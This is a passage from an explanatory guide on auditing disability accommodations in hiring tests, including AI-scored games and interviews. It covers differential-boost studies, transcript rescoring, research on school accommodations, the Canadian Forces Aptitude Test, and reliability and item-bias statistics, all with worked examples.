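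| Both gain equally | 42 to 47 | 50 to 55 | 0 | Check the margin of error, then reconsider the standard conditions |
| Nobody gains | 42 to 42 | 50 to 50 | 0 | Find out whether people used the change, then look for a better one |

If only disabled people gain, the accommodation has probably removed a barrier, but this pattern can be misleading. The National Research Council gives the example of a class that takes a spelling test and then a second one in which students may ask for a dictionary. Students who are still learning English improve, and native speakers don't. This is the pattern that the interaction hypothesis predicts, yet the second test no longer measures spelling. The native speakers may not have improved because they didn't bother to ask for a dictionary, or because they were already close to their best possible score.

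When non-disabled volunteers already score near the maximum, a study can show a differential boost even if the accommodation helps everyone. Suppose the insurer used an easier game with a maximum of 60 points, and non-disabled volunteers averaged 58 in the standard time. Extra time could raise their average by at most 2 points, however useful it was. If the disabled volunteers went from 50 to 57, the differential boost would be at least 5 points, but much of it might disappear on a harder game. The auditor should count how many people in each cell reached the top score and, if there are many, repeat the study with harder puzzles. But puzzles that are too hard for the disabled volunteers can hide the benefit of an accommodation.

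Even without a ceiling, the employer can't tell from the boost whether the accommodation is the right size. A gain of 7 points could undercorrect for a barrier that lowers scores by 10 points or overcorrect for one that lowers them by 4. To find out, they need another measure of ability, such as later job performance.

The insurer's actual result, in which both groups gained but disabled people gained more, is the hardest to judge. Researchers who accept the weaker form of the interaction hypothesis would count it in favor of extra time. Furlano and colleagues cite Lovett and Lewandowski, who object that it's unfair to withhold a benefit from people who would also have used it. At the insurer's pass mark of 55, a non-disabled candidate who scores 54 in the standard time would average 56 with extra time, so the time limit may be why she didn't get the job. This supports extending the limit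 for everyone rather than for nobody. If the insurer did so, disabled people would average 49 and non-disabled people 52, and the remaining gap might be due to another barrier or to real differences between the volunteers.

If both groups gain equally, extra time helps everyone. Furlano and colleagues found no detectable difference between the groups' gains in either study, and concluded that extra time was not an appropriate accommodation on that test. Their conclusion makes sense if the employer has to keep the standard time limit for everyone else. But the result could equally suggest that the limit is too short. It also wouldn't justify refusing an individual's request, since a group average can't establish what one person needs.

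An estimated boost that isn't statistically different from zero may be too imprecise to interpret. With 50 people per cell, an estimate of zero has a margin of error of 5.5 points, so a true boost of 5 points is still plausible. If the auditor decided in advance that a boost of less than 3 points wouldn't matter, the study can support the conclusion that the groups gain about equally only if the whole confidence interval lies between −3 and 3. Even with an estimate of exactly zero, this would take about 171 people per cell.

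When nobody gains, the auditor should first check whether the volunteers used the accommodation. If the game's records show that most people stopped before the standard limit, the study tested only the effect of offering extra time. If people did use it, the accommodation may not match the barrier. A player who can't follow a fast-moving shape may do no better with ten minutes than with five. The auditor should ask the disabled volunteers what gave them trouble and test something that addresses it. The game may still be biased, because the 8-point gap between the groups remains.

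The boost on its own can also be misleading when a change makes things worse for non-disabled people. In one study that the National Research Council discusses, simplified English narrowed the gap between English learners and native speakers, mainly because the native speakers scored lower. If the insurer's disabled volunteers stayed at 42 while the others fell from 50 to 45, the formula would give

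(42 − 42) − (45 − 50) = 5

which is the same boost as before, although the change helped nobody. An audit should therefore always report all four averages.

### When the average hides different people

The insurer's disabled volunteers gained 7 points on average. Suppose half of them have low vision and half have a tremor. Those with low vision gained 12 points, because they had more time to make out the shapes. Those with a tremor gained only 2, because extra time doesn't restore the bonus for quick clicks. The boosts for the two groups are

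12 − 2 = 10

2 − 2 = 0

Reporting only the overall boost of 5 would understate the benefit for one group and wrongly suggest that extra time had solved the other group's problem.

In published studies, researchers often group different disabilities together because they can't find enough people with any one of them. Most of the disabled students in Elliott and colleagues' study had learning disabilities, and the researchers put the others in the same group to increase statistical power. Of the 24 trainees in Furlano and colleagues' disabled group, 14 reported only an attention disorder and three reported only dyslexia. Extra time could easily help people with one of these conditions more than people with the other.

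People with the same diagnosis may respond differently to the same accommodation. Cawthon and colleagues argue that an accommodation's effect depends on the person and the test as well as the accommodation. In one study they review, extra time on a math test helped students with only reading difficulties more than it helped students with math difficulties. The insurer should therefore group volunteers both by diagnosis and by the barrier they face, such as being unable to follow small moving shapes.

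Splitting the sample makes each estimate less precise. With 25 people with low vision and 50 non-disabled people per cell, the margin of error for the low-vision group's boost is 6.8 points. If the auditor can't recruit more people, studying one barrier is better than splitting the sample across four and learning little about any of them.

Looking at individual results can help if the auditor allows for chance. In Elliott and colleagues' study, 9 of the 73 disabled students (12%) did worse with accommodations. An accommodation such as having someone read the directions aloud may well distract some people. But 13% of the non-disabled students who received accommodations also did worse, and each student's result came from only eight tasks, so at least some of the disabled students' losses were probably random.

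### Scoring the same answer twice

All of these designs change the conditions under which a person takes the test. With AI scoring, an auditor can instead keep the person's performance fixed and change how the software processes it. A recorded interview answer can go through the scoring model twice, once with the automatic transcript and once with a transcript made by a person. The candidate's words, mood and effort are identical both times, so there is no practice effect. The procedure has five steps:

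1. Record people with atypical speech, such as dysarthria or a stammer, and other people answering the same questions.
2. Save the automatic transcript that the interview software produces for each answer.
3. Have someone who doesn't know the scores transcribe each answer by hand.
4. Run both transcripts through the same version of the scoring model.
5. Calculate the boost, treating the human transcript as the accommodation.

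Suppose the insurer's interview software gives these average scores out of 100:

| | Automatic transcript | Human transcript | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with atypical speech | 54 | 63 | 9 |
| Others | 66 | 67 | 1 |

(63 − 54) − (67 − 66) = 8

The pass mark is 60, so the average person with atypical speech fails with the automatic transcript and passes with the human one. The comparison group is still necessary because human transcripts may be tidier in ways that raise anyone's score. Here, that effect accounts for about 1 point.

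No published hiring study appears to have used the boost design with disabled candidates. Hickman and colleagues came closest, producing one human and four automatic transcripts of the answers from two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. Commercial speech recognition was less accurate for some groups, but this did not lead to meaningful bias in the interview scores. The study compared groups by first language, race and gender, not disability, and transcription errors are far larger for severe dysarthria than for most speakers. The researchers also trained models on the different transcripts. A model trained on automatic transcripts may become less sensitive to their errors, so the insurer has to test the model it uses, without retraining it.

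Research outside hiring suggests that transcription errors can distort scores more for people without an impairment than for people with one. Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment*, scored recordings of 158 patients taking a test of memory and attention, using both human and automatic transcripts. When the software used automatic transcripts instead of human ones, the correlation between its scores and experts' scores fell from 0.87 to 0.82 for patients with dementia and from 0.70 to 0.51 for patients with no cognitive impairment. In one task, the patients with no impairment said a series of letters so quickly that the speech recognition software began repeating itself.

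Automatic scores can also be too high. Loukina and Buzick (2017), in *Use of Automated Scoring in Spoken Language Assessments*, studied people with speech or hearing impairments who had taken an English test. The software made more transcription errors for them than for a control group, yet it tended to score them higher than human raters did. If the insurer found a negative boost, it shouldn't assume that the automatic score was the fairer one. Experienced agents could rate the answers to help show which transcript leads to the more accurate score.

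The auditor has to decide in advance whether the human transcripts should be verbatim or give only the intended words, the two versions that Toyin and colleagues compared. Using both can show more about why a score is low. Suppose people with atypical speech average 54 with the automatic transcript, 60 with a verbatim one and 63 with one that leaves out repetitions. Recognition errors then account for 6 of the 9 points, and the scoring model's response to repetitions accounts for the other 3, which better speech recognition would not recover. The human transcripts should also follow the software's style for numbers and punctuation, because a model might score "20 percent" differently from "twenty percent".

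Language models can score the same text differently from one run to the next, so the auditor should score each transcript several times and average the results. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) averages three runs when comparing predictions of anxiety and depression from human and automatic transcripts. Switching transcripts changed the predictions by an average of 1 point or less for two of the models and by an average of up to 2 points for a third. The choice of scoring model mattered more than the choice of speech recognition software, so a result from one interview product may not apply to another, or to the same product after an update.

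A boost near zero is reassuring only if the model's scores depend on what candidates say. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) describes a known fault in automatic scoring called overstability, in which a large change to a transcript hardly moves the score. An overstable model would give similar scores to an accurate transcript and a garbled one. The auditor can test for this by replacing some good answers with irrelevant ones. If the scores barely fall, transcription errors may be harmless only because the scores have little to do with the answers.

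The study should use the errors the software actually makes instead of inserting the same errors into everyone's transcripts. In an experiment reported in *Lost in Transcription* (2026), viewers rated speakers lower when their subtitles contained errors, and the drop was equally large for speakers with and without standard American accents. One group can still be rated lower overall if the software makes more errors for that group. Recruiters who watch interviews with automatic subtitles may also blame candidates for the software's mistakes.

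Rescoring needs relatively few recordings. Suppose the insurer has 30 people in each group, and individual gains have a standard deviation of 10 points for people with atypical speech and 3 points for others. The margin for the boost is

1.96 × √(10²/30 + 3²/30) = 3.7

so the insurer's estimate would be 8 ± 3.7.

A human transcript corrects only one stage of the scoring. The insurer's applicant with dysarthria scored 56, having lost 5 points to transcription errors and 3 to pauses. An accurate transcript would raise her score to 61, which is enough to pass, but she would still lose 3 points for pauses. If the vendor can switch off the pause feature, the auditor can rescore the same recording without it. The insurer could likewise recalculate its game scores without the bonus for quick clicks. Rescoring can't recover anything the applicant didn't have time to say in her two minutes. The insurer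 would have to record new answers with a longer limit to measure that loss.

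## What accommodation studies have found

Researchers have run nearly all accommodation experiments on schoolchildren and university students, with mixed results. In 2003, Sireci and colleagues completed a review that the National Research Council had commissioned for *Keeping Score for All*. They found more than 150 studies related to test accommodations, but only 38 that analyzed data on how accommodations affect scores. Of those, 26 were about disability and 12 were about students learning English.

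Students in every group generally scored higher with accommodations, including non-disabled students, who gained especially from extra time. The interaction hypothesis, in its usual strict form, holds that an accommodation does little or nothing for people who don't need it. Sireci and colleagues concluded that this form of the hypothesis was "on shaky ground".

### Experiments in schools

The Council lists 14 experimental studies of disabled students. In six, disabled students gained more than others or were the only ones to gain. Two others found this pattern only in part, two found gains in both groups, and four found no gains for disabled students.

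The type of accommodation doesn't explain the disagreement, because five of the experiments had someone read the test aloud and still produced all four possible patterns. Tindal and colleagues (1998) found gains only for disabled students. Weston (2002) and Johnson (2000) found larger gains for disabled students, though Johnson's evidence was only partial. Meloy and colleagues (2000) found similar gains in both groups, and Kosciolek and Ysseldyke (2000) found no gains in either. Some of the experiments that found no gains may have had samples too small to detect them, but the Council's list doesn't give the sample sizes or margins of error needed to judge this.

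Fletcher and colleagues (2006) got a much clearer result when they randomly assigned third-graders in Texas to take the state reading test in the usual way or with accommodations. Some of the children had dyslexia and struggled to decode printed words, while the others decoded at an average level. The accommodated children took the test in two sessions, and someone read the proper nouns and the opening phrases of the comprehension questions aloud to them. Only the children with dyslexia did better with the accommodations, and their odds of passing rose sevenfold.

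Odds are the number of people who pass divided by the number who fail, so a sevenfold rise in the odds means a smaller rise in the pass rate. If 30% of a group passed under standard conditions, the odds would be 30/70, or 0.43. Seven times that is 3, so three children would pass for every one who failed, a pass rate of 75%.

Fletcher and colleagues probably got a clear answer because they chose one well-defined difficulty and accommodations that addressed it. Many of the Council's studies, by contrast, gave a single accommodation to "students with disabilities" as a group. But their Texas experiment can't show whether the reading aloud or the second session helped more, because the accommodated children had both.

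Helwig and Tindal (2003), another study on the Council's list, found that teachers could not accurately predict which students would benefit from having a test read aloud. Recruiters usually know candidates less well than teachers know their students, so they are unlikely to do better and should ask candidates what works.

### What the averages hide

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. To put different tests on one scale, it usually divides each gain by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives an effect size. On the insurer's game, where the standard deviation is 10 points, an effect size of 0.3 would be 3 points.

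*A Meta-Analysis of Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Vanchu-Orosco, 2012) combined 119 effect sizes from 34 studies. Accommodations raised scores by an average effect size of 0.30 for disabled students and 0.17 for other students. Vanchu-Orosco reads this as support for a differential boost, meaning that accommodations help disabled students more, and describes the other students' gain as little, though it is more than half as large as the disabled students' gain. Tindal summarizes several other meta-analyses, including one of extra time by Gregg and Nelson (2012) and one of reading aloud by Buzick and Stone (2014).

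| Meta-analysis | Accommodation | Disabled students' gain | Others' gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanchu-Orosco | All types | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Gregg and Nelson | Extra time | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Buzick and Stone | Reading aloud a math test | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

A difference of 0.13 would be 1.3 points on the insurer's game. Detecting a boost that small with four separate groups would take about 1,860 people in each. If everyone played both versions and the scores correlated at 0.8, the insurer would still need about 370 disabled volunteers and 370 others. Few employers could recruit that many people for either design, so an employer should choose an accommodation that it has reason to think will work much better than average for the people it tests.

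How much it helps to read a test aloud to students depends on the test. Buzick and Stone found that this accommodation raised disabled students' scores by 0.56 standard deviations on reading tests, about four times as much as on math tests. On the math tests, they found no evidence that it helped disabled students more than other students. Reading aloud helps most when decoding print is the main obstacle, but on a reading test it may also replace part of the skill being measured.

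Vanchu-Orosco also tried to explain why the gains varied so much between studies. Test characteristics accounted for 35% of the variation, the description of the students for 22%, and the accommodation itself for only 7%. A vendor that promises an improvement because "extended time works" is therefore relying on the factor that explained the least variation of the three.

The two estimates for extra time differ widely. Vanchu-Orosco's average for changes to timing or scheduling was 0.47 for disabled students, about half of Gregg and Nelson's 0.90. Gregg and Nelson had only nine studies, all of students with learning disabilities, and only three of them reported how those disabilities were identified. With so little information about the students, it's hard to know whom either average describes.

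Most of the evidence is about learning disabilities. Vanchu-Orosco found only one usable result on changes to the test setting and three on changes to how students respond, such as dictating answers. Cawthon and Leppo (2013), also summarized by Tindal, reviewed 16 studies of students who were deaf or hard of hearing and found that sign language interpreters, simplified English and extra time all made little difference.

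### What test logs can and can't show

Much of the recent work uses computer logs from a single test, the 2017 national mathematics assessment for American eighth-graders. Students normally had 30 minutes for a block of 15 questions, but those with an extra-time accommodation could take up to 90 minutes. The logs show which students were allowed extra time and which of them used it.

In *Universal by Design*, Ogut, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared 530 disabled students who worked past the 30-minute mark with 1,140 who could have done so but didn't. Those who used the extra time averaged 6.57 points out of 25, compared with 5.22 for those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for differences in students' backgrounds, parents' education, schools and the questions. One of their methods gave more weight to students in each group who resembled those in the other. After these adjustments, students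 who used extra time were 3.5 to 4.2 percentage points more likely to answer a question correctly.

The adjustments did not account for the students' earlier math results or how hard they tried. Someone who understands the questions and cares about the test has more reason to keep working after 30 minutes than someone who has given up. So the extra time may have raised the scores, or the students who stayed may have been likely to score higher anyway.

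Another comparison suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. Wei and Zhang's *Extended Time Accommodation and the Academic, Behavioral, and Psychological Outcomes of Students* (2023) used the same test to study students with learning disabilities. Students who used extra time scored higher than those who had no accommodation, but students who were given extra time and didn't use it scored lower. Having unused time is unlikely to have lowered their scores, so the groups probably differed in other ways. Those differences could also explain some of the advantage of the students who used the extra time.

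The figures from Ogut and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of comparison. The average for everyone who was allowed extra time, whether or not they used it, was

(530 × 6.57 + 1,140 × 5.22) / 1,670 = 5.65

Disabled students who weren't allowed extra time averaged 5.84. Extra time looks helpful when students are compared by whether they used it, but slightly harmful when they are compared by whether they were allowed it. Neither comparison measures its effect, because schools decided who was allowed extra time and students decided whether to use it.

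The same problem can reverse a result. Tindal describes a study by Ricci (2015) in which students who had a reading test read aloud to them scored 0.46 to 1.02 standard deviations lower than students who didn't, depending on the state, presumably because schools had chosen weaker readers for the accommodation. Tam (2020) compared matched students on later national tests and found that having the test read aloud helped.

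Low scores among people who use an on-screen tool can also be wrongly blamed on the tool. Ogut and colleagues found that disabled students who used an equation editor on a question were 21 to 32 percentage points less likely to get it right. They suggest that the editor distracted students or was difficult to use. But it was available only on some questions, mostly ones where students had to enter their own answer, and those may be harder to get right than multiple-choice questions. Similarly, if an employer finds in its logs that candidates who open a game's magnifier score lower than those who don't, the most likely explanation is that they have trouble seeing the display.

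Digital Promise's *Rethinking Testing Accommodations to Effectively Support Learners* (2025) reports on breaks and extra time among more than 2,700 disabled students who took the 2017 test. Those who had only extra time scored higher than those who had both, and those who had only breaks scored lowest. The article suggests that breaks may interrupt students' concentration, but the groups also differed before the test began. It reports that extra time tended to go to students with learning disabilities, while students with emotional or behavioral difficulties were more likely to get breaks.

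The journal article behind this report has a more careful title, *Examining Associations Between Accommodation Types and Student Outcomes* (2025). The National Center on Educational Outcomes (NCEO), a research center at the University of Minnesota, also describes the result more cautiously, writing in its *Accommodations Toolkit* that adding breaks to extra time made no significant difference to scores in what appears to be the same study. This finding gives an employer no basis for refusing breaks to a candidate who asks for them.

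The logs do show that most students don't use their extra time. Only 32% of the eligible students in Ogut and colleagues' study worked past the normal limit, and Teachers College's *Research Question 1*, a page from a research project on extra time, puts the figure at about 28% for the same test. Students who thought the test was unimportant were less likely to use the extra time. Digital Promise's *Making Extended Time Work for All Students* (2025) adds that extra time seems to help students who already work methodically, while others lose interest however long they have.

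Low use can make an effective accommodation look weak. Suppose 30% of the people who are offered extra time use it, and they gain 5 points each. The average gain from the offer is then

0.30 × 5 = 1.5

points. This may help to explain why IES, the research agency of the US Department of Education, describes extra time as having "only a very weak positive effect" on scores overall. An auditor should report both the average gain from offering an accommodation and the share of people who used it. Comparing only the users with everyone else would bring back the selection problem, even in a randomized study.

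### The Canadian Forces Aptitude Test

The evidence closest to hiring comes from the Canadian Armed Forces, which use the Canadian Forces Aptitude Test to select recruits. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions in three timed parts: 15 verbal questions in 5 minutes, 15 spatial questions in 10 minutes and 30 problem-solving questions in 30 minutes. Furlano and colleagues first investigated whether speed affected the scores, then ran two boost studies of extra time.

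For the first study, they used the results of 12,555 applicants who took the test in 2017. They calculated a speed quotient for each question, which is the share of failures to answer correctly that came from running out of time:

speed quotient = not reached / (not reached + wrong or skipped)

On the insurer's game, 380 of 1,000 candidates never reach the last puzzle. Suppose another 220 reach it but don't solve it. The quotient for that puzzle is

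380 / (380 + 220) = 0.63

The researchers treated 0.30 as the point at which speed substantially affects a question. No question on the military test exceeded 0.23, though the figures rose toward the end of each part. A statistical model with separate factors for speed fitted the results no better than a model without them. Furlano and colleagues concluded that speed was not a factor in the test.

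The quotient can undercount unreached questions on any multiple-choice test because it counts a question as not reached only if the applicant left it and every later question blank. Someone who notices that 20 seconds remain and clicks an answer to each of the last five questions is counted as having reached all of them. An employer that uses this method should also look at response times and count very fast answers at the end separately.

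In the boost studies, researchers compared scores on a practice version of the test under the normal time limit and with 50% more time. The military trainees took the test on paper, and the university students took it on computers.

| | Trainees | University students |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 122 | 234 |
| With a learning disability or attention disorder | 24 | 27 |
| Average score at the normal limit | 38.35 | 34.86 |
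| Average score with 50% more time | 39.41 | 37.70 |
| Gain | 1.06 | 2.84 |
| Questions attempted at the normal limit | 57.14 | 56.64 |
| Questions attempted with 50% more time | 59.25 | 59.48 |

Extra time raised scores overall in both studies, and neither found a significant difference between the gains of disabled and non-disabled people. The students' gains were almost entirely in problem solving, where their average rose from 14.49 to 17.27. They had already attempted nearly every verbal question within the normal five minutes, so extra time made almost no difference to their verbal scores.

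Students given 50% more time got nearly three more answers correct, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that speed is not a factor. Slower pacing may explain part of the gain, but the boost studies test the time limit more directly than the speed quotient does, because they show how scores change when people get more time.

The evidence that disabled people gained no more than others is weaker than it appears. The article's main tables give averages by time limit and by disability, but not each group's average under each time limit, which would show how much each group gained. For the trainees, the published statistics imply that the groups' gains differed by about 0.4 of a question, with a margin of error of about 0.9. The article doesn't show which group gained more. If it was the disabled trainees, their true extra gain could be as large as 1.3 questions, or about a fifth of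 a standard deviation, which is more than Vanchu-Orosco found on average.

The trainees were also a selected group. The forces use this test to choose recruits, so the trainees had presumably passed it already, and people who had failed because of a disability weren't in the study. This may be why the disabled trainees scored almost the same as the others (38.29 compared with 38.37). An employer that tests an accommodation on its current staff will have the same problem.

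Among the university students, who hadn't been through military selection, participants with disabilities averaged 32.52 and those without disabilities averaged 36.77. But this study's published results contain errors. One table gives students with disabilities an average of 19.48 on the verbal part, which has only 15 questions. The article also reports identical test statistics for the scores and the number of questions attempted, so at least one set is probably wrong. The study's finding of no differential boost therefore deserves little weight until someone reanalyzes the data.

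The student study does offer employers a useful method. Furlano and colleagues checked scores at several points between the normal 30-minute limit and the end of the test. Compared with the normal limit, the effect size for problem solving was 0.26 with about an eighth more time, 0.46 with a quarter more, 0.66 with three eighths more and 0.69 with half more. The benefit had nearly levelled off by about 41 minutes.

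The insurer could do the same with its game. It could give volunteers a very generous time limit, use the game's records to calculate the average score at each minute, and find when that average stops rising. Volunteers may work more slowly when they have more time, so the insurer should then try the new limit on a fresh group. It should also plot disabled volunteers' scores separately, because they may keep rising after everyone else's have levelled off.

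### The dispute over extra time

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the finding that extra time helps non-disabled people. Furlano and colleagues argue that this finding makes it unfair to give extra time only to some people. They cite Hollenbeck (2002), who holds that an accommodation must be based on need, and that testers must offer a change to everyone if it is merely beneficial. The objection is strongest when an employer ranks candidates. If the insurer interviews only the top 100, anyone who moves up the list because of extra time pushes someone else down.

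In a 2005 article, Sireci and colleagues argued that an accommodation isn't necessarily unfair if it helps all students but helps disabled students more. In a passage Tindal quotes, they suggest that the standard conditions may be "too stringent for all students". On this view, a non-disabled person who would gain from extra time has reason to object to the time limit, but not to a disabled person receiving extra time.

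The disagreement depends largely on whether the test is supposed to measure speed. Furlano and colleagues point out that some theories treat speed of thinking as part of intelligence, but a hiring test has to measure what the job requires. An employer hiring dispatchers can therefore defend a tight time limit more easily than the insurer can.

The Canadian evidence supports the second view more than Furlano and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Their first study found that the test measures ability, not speed. If so, the forces could allow more time and still measure what they want to measure. The other two studies found that the normal limit lowers people's scores. Together, these findings support a longer limit better than they support denying extra time to disabled applicants. Furlano and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say their results can inform decisions about changing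 the limit.

If an employer can't change the time limit, perhaps because a vendor controls it, it matters whether giving extra time only to disabled candidates would be more unfair than refusing it. In the insurer's boost study, extra time raised disabled volunteers' scores by 7 points and other volunteers' scores by 2. If the general benefit is the same for both groups, giving extra time only to disabled candidates puts everyone else at a 2-point disadvantage, while refusing it puts disabled candidates at a 5-point disadvantage. The insurer would therefore do less harm by giving the extra time. If both groups had gained 2 points, giving extra time only to disabled candidates would still put the others at a 2-point disadvantage, but refusing it would not disadvantage disabled candidates as a group.

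These averages don't settle an individual's request. The ADA does not excuse an employer from accommodating a candidate just because other candidates would also have liked more time.

A longer time limit for everyone would remove most of the unfairness on both sides, but some people would still need more. NCEO's *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of K–12 Test Accommodations* summarizes a case study by Karlsson and colleagues of a nine-year-old with cerebral palsy who answered questions by operating a single switch. The child could complete three of five cognitive tests this way and scored above average on most measures, but needed much more time. The researchers recommended spreading such tests over several sessions. No reasonable limit for all candidates would suit someone who answers this way, so an employer has to be willing to make exceptions even to a generous limit.

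### Applying the findings to job applicants

School research is not moving toward the questions employers need answered. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers most often studied how accommodations affected scores, but since 2022 they have more often studied how schools provide them and what students and teachers think of them. NCEO found 13 studies of accommodations in American schools published in 2024. Only six compared scores, and eight had fewer than 50 participants. Nine included students with learning disabilities, but only two included students with visual impairments and only two included students with hearing impairments.

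In a small study by Oakes, ten students with learning disabilities took a math test in an ordinary room and in a more comfortable one with better lighting and a familiar supervisor. Eight were less anxious in the second room, but only half scored higher there. So a candidate may report that an accommodation made a test much more bearable even if their score doesn't change. Employers still have good reason to offer it, because a less stressful test may keep good candidates from dropping out.

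Age is one reason for caution about applying school results to adults. Tindal describes a meta-analysis of 23 studies of reading aloud, in which Li (2014) found larger effects for elementary students than for middle school students, and no significant effect for high school students. Adults who have found ways to cope with a reading difficulty may gain even less. But the adults who ask for help may be those with the most severe difficulties, and Li's averages don't represent them.

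Li also found that reading aloud worked better when done by a person than by a computer or recording. A human reader might slow down for a difficult sentence or give away an answer by emphasizing a word. Hiring tests usually rely on software, so a text-to-speech button may not help as much as the readers in the older studies did.

Applicants also have more at stake than eighth-graders taking the national mathematics test, most of whom leave their extra time unused. Extra time could therefore have a larger effect in hiring than in the national data, for both disabled and non-disabled candidates. The Canadian boost studies don't show whether it does, because neither group was competing for a job.

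Adults often use their own accommodations. A blind applicant may have used the same screen reader for 15 years, whereas a child in an experiment may be using a tool for the first time. The benefit could be far larger than the school averages suggest if the insurer's game works with the applicant's own software, but smaller if it works only with an unfamiliar reader built in by the vendor.

Finally, the tests in these studies mostly had right and wrong answers, and extra time can only help people find more of the right ones. In a recorded interview scored by AI, a longer limit gives a candidate with slow speech more room to explain, but it also creates more chances for transcription errors and more pauses for the scoring model to count. The same accommodation could therefore raise one part of the score and lower another. Averages from school tests can't show which effect will be larger, so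 the insurer would have to record candidates under both limits and compare the results.

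## Checking that accommodated scores mean the same

The spelling test with a dictionary showed that a differential boost can appear even when an accommodation gives away part of the answer. The insurer would have the same problem if it described its puzzles aloud to candidates with low vision, for example by saying "each shape has one more side than the last".

The National Research Council concluded that studies of how much scores rise or fall with accommodations cannot show whether accommodated scores support the same inferences as ordinary ones. An auditor also needs to know how consistent the accommodated scores are, whether the questions still work as intended and, above all, how the scores relate to measures outside the test.

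### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of scores when the same people take equivalent versions of a test. To estimate it for the accommodated game, the auditor has volunteers play two sets of equally difficult puzzles, both with the accommodation, and correlates the scores. Other volunteers do the same under standard conditions. The auditor then converts each correlation into a standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical size of the random error in one person's score:

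SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

If the standard game has a reliability of 0.84, its SEM is

10 × √(1 − 0.84) = 4

Comparing standard errors of measurement (SEMs) is better than comparing reliabilities, because reliability also depends on how much scores vary within a group. If accommodated players had a standard deviation of 8 and the same SEM of 4 as other players, their reliability would be only 0.75, even though their scores would be just as precise.

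A larger standard error of measurement (SEM) under the accommodation is a sign of a problem. One possible cause is that some human readers explain the puzzles better than others. If the pass mark is 55, a candidate whose scores would average 60 over many attempts has about an 11% chance of failing any one attempt with an SEM of 4, and about a 20% chance with an SEM of 6.

Fifty volunteers are enough to find a serious problem but not a subtle one, because at that sample size a reliability of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.91. Even high reliability doesn't rule out a barrier that affects scores consistently.

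*The Flagging Test Scores of Individuals with Disabilities* (Gregg, Mather and colleagues, 2002) reviews the evidence on the SAT, the American college admissions test. It cites research on an earlier version of the test that found comparable standard errors of measurement with standard and extended time. Nobody had formally repeated the comparison on the version then in use. Employers will often find that such a comparison hasn't been repeated after a vendor updates its tool.

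### Factor structure and measurement invariance

If the puzzles all measure reasoning, people who solve one should tend to solve the others. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for the smallest number of underlying abilities, or factors, that could produce the pattern of correlations between items. In the simplest model, each item follows an equation:

item score = intercept + loading × ability + error

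The loading is how strongly the item depends on the ability, and the intercept reflects how easy the item is. A test has measurement invariance if these numbers are the same with and without the accommodation. Researchers usually check this in steps:

1. Do the same items group together under both conditions?
2. Are the loadings equal?
3. Are the intercepts equal? (For items marked right or wrong, researchers compare "thresholds", which do the same job.)

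If the intercepts differ, two people with the same ability can expect different scores on an item depending on which version they took.

A failed check alone isn't enough to tell which version is at fault. Under the insurer's standard time limit, the last few puzzles might form a second factor, because solving them depends partly on whether a player reaches them. With extra time, that factor might disappear. The two versions would then differ in structure because the accommodated game was a purer measure of reasoning.

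Lindstrom (2006) compared SAT scores earned with standard and extended time in a sample of 4,952 people. Loadings, thresholds and the spread of the factors were equivalent, so there was no real evidence that the test's internal structure differed or that the scores should be interpreted differently. But this method can miss an accommodation's effect if it helps equally on every item, because that looks the same as higher ability.

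Few employers could run this analysis, which usually takes several hundred people per condition and a record of every answer. A vendor with many customers might have the data. A recorded interview with four or five questions has too few questions for the method to work well, however many people take it.

### Differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item is harder for one group than for another among people of equal ability. Auditors can look for it with simpler arithmetic and somewhat smaller samples. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts players into bands by total score, which stands in for ability, and compares how many players from each group in each band solved a particular puzzle.

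Suppose the insurer suspects a puzzle with a fast-rotating shape. It compares 200 people who played under standard conditions with 40 who had extra time.

| Total score | Standard, solved (A) | Standard, not solved (B) | Extra time, solved (C) | Extra time, not solved (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 40 | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| 50–59 | 75 | 25 | 12 | 8 |

The method combines the bands into one odds ratio, where N is the number of people in a band and Σ means adding up the bands:

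odds ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

(40 × 15 / 120 + 75 × 8 / 120) / (60 × 5 / 120 + 25 × 12 / 120) = 10 / 5 = 2

Among people with similar totals, the odds of solving this puzzle are twice as high for standard players. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF, and test developers commonly treat anything above about 1.9 or below about 0.53 as large. But with only 40 people in the smaller group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.95 to 4.2, so chance could explain the result. Checking 30 puzzles at the usual 5% level would produce one or two false alarms on average.

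The direction of DIF is a clue to its cause. If puzzles with moving shapes are unusually hard for accommodated players, extra time hasn't removed every barrier. If accommodated players find a puzzle unusually easy, the accommodation may be giving away the answer, as the spoken descriptions would. Someone who knows the game should look at each suspect puzzle before the vendor removes it.

*The Assessment of Students With Disabilities in Kentucky* (Koretz, 1997) shows how accommodated scores can fail to mean the same as other scores. Kentucky included most disabled students in its 1995 state tests and recorded their accommodations. Koretz found little DIF among disabled students without accommodations, but DIF was common among those with them, and often large in mathematics. Fourth-graders with learning disabilities who had certain combinations of accommodations also had implausibly high average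 scores, well above those of non-disabled students. Dictating answers to an adult had by far the strongest association with high scores, and the adult may have improved answers while writing them down. However, only about 20% of the disabled fourth-graders took the test without accommodations, and they probably differed from the rest in other ways.

*Examining the Impact of Accommodations and Universal Design on Test Accessibility* (Kavanaugh, 2017) reports a more encouraging result from a science test for 11th-graders in three New England states. Items worked in broadly the same way without accommodations, with accommodations on paper, and with accommodations built into a computer version. However, nine items showed differential item functioning (DIF) for students accommodated on paper, and eight did for those using the computer. Four items showed DIF in both groups and would be the first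 to inspect.

Like factor analysis, DIF analysis can't detect a problem that affects every item equally. If the insurer's display made every puzzle equally harder, it would also lower the total scores of candidates with low vision. The auditor would then be matching them to people who reason less well than they do, so no single puzzle would stand out.

### Agreement with human raters

An AI-scored interview has too few questions for a useful DIF analysis, but the auditor can compare the software's scores with those of trained people. At the insurer, experienced agents would score the recorded answers against the same criteria without seeing the software's scores. Two agents should score each answer, so the auditor also knows how closely people agree.

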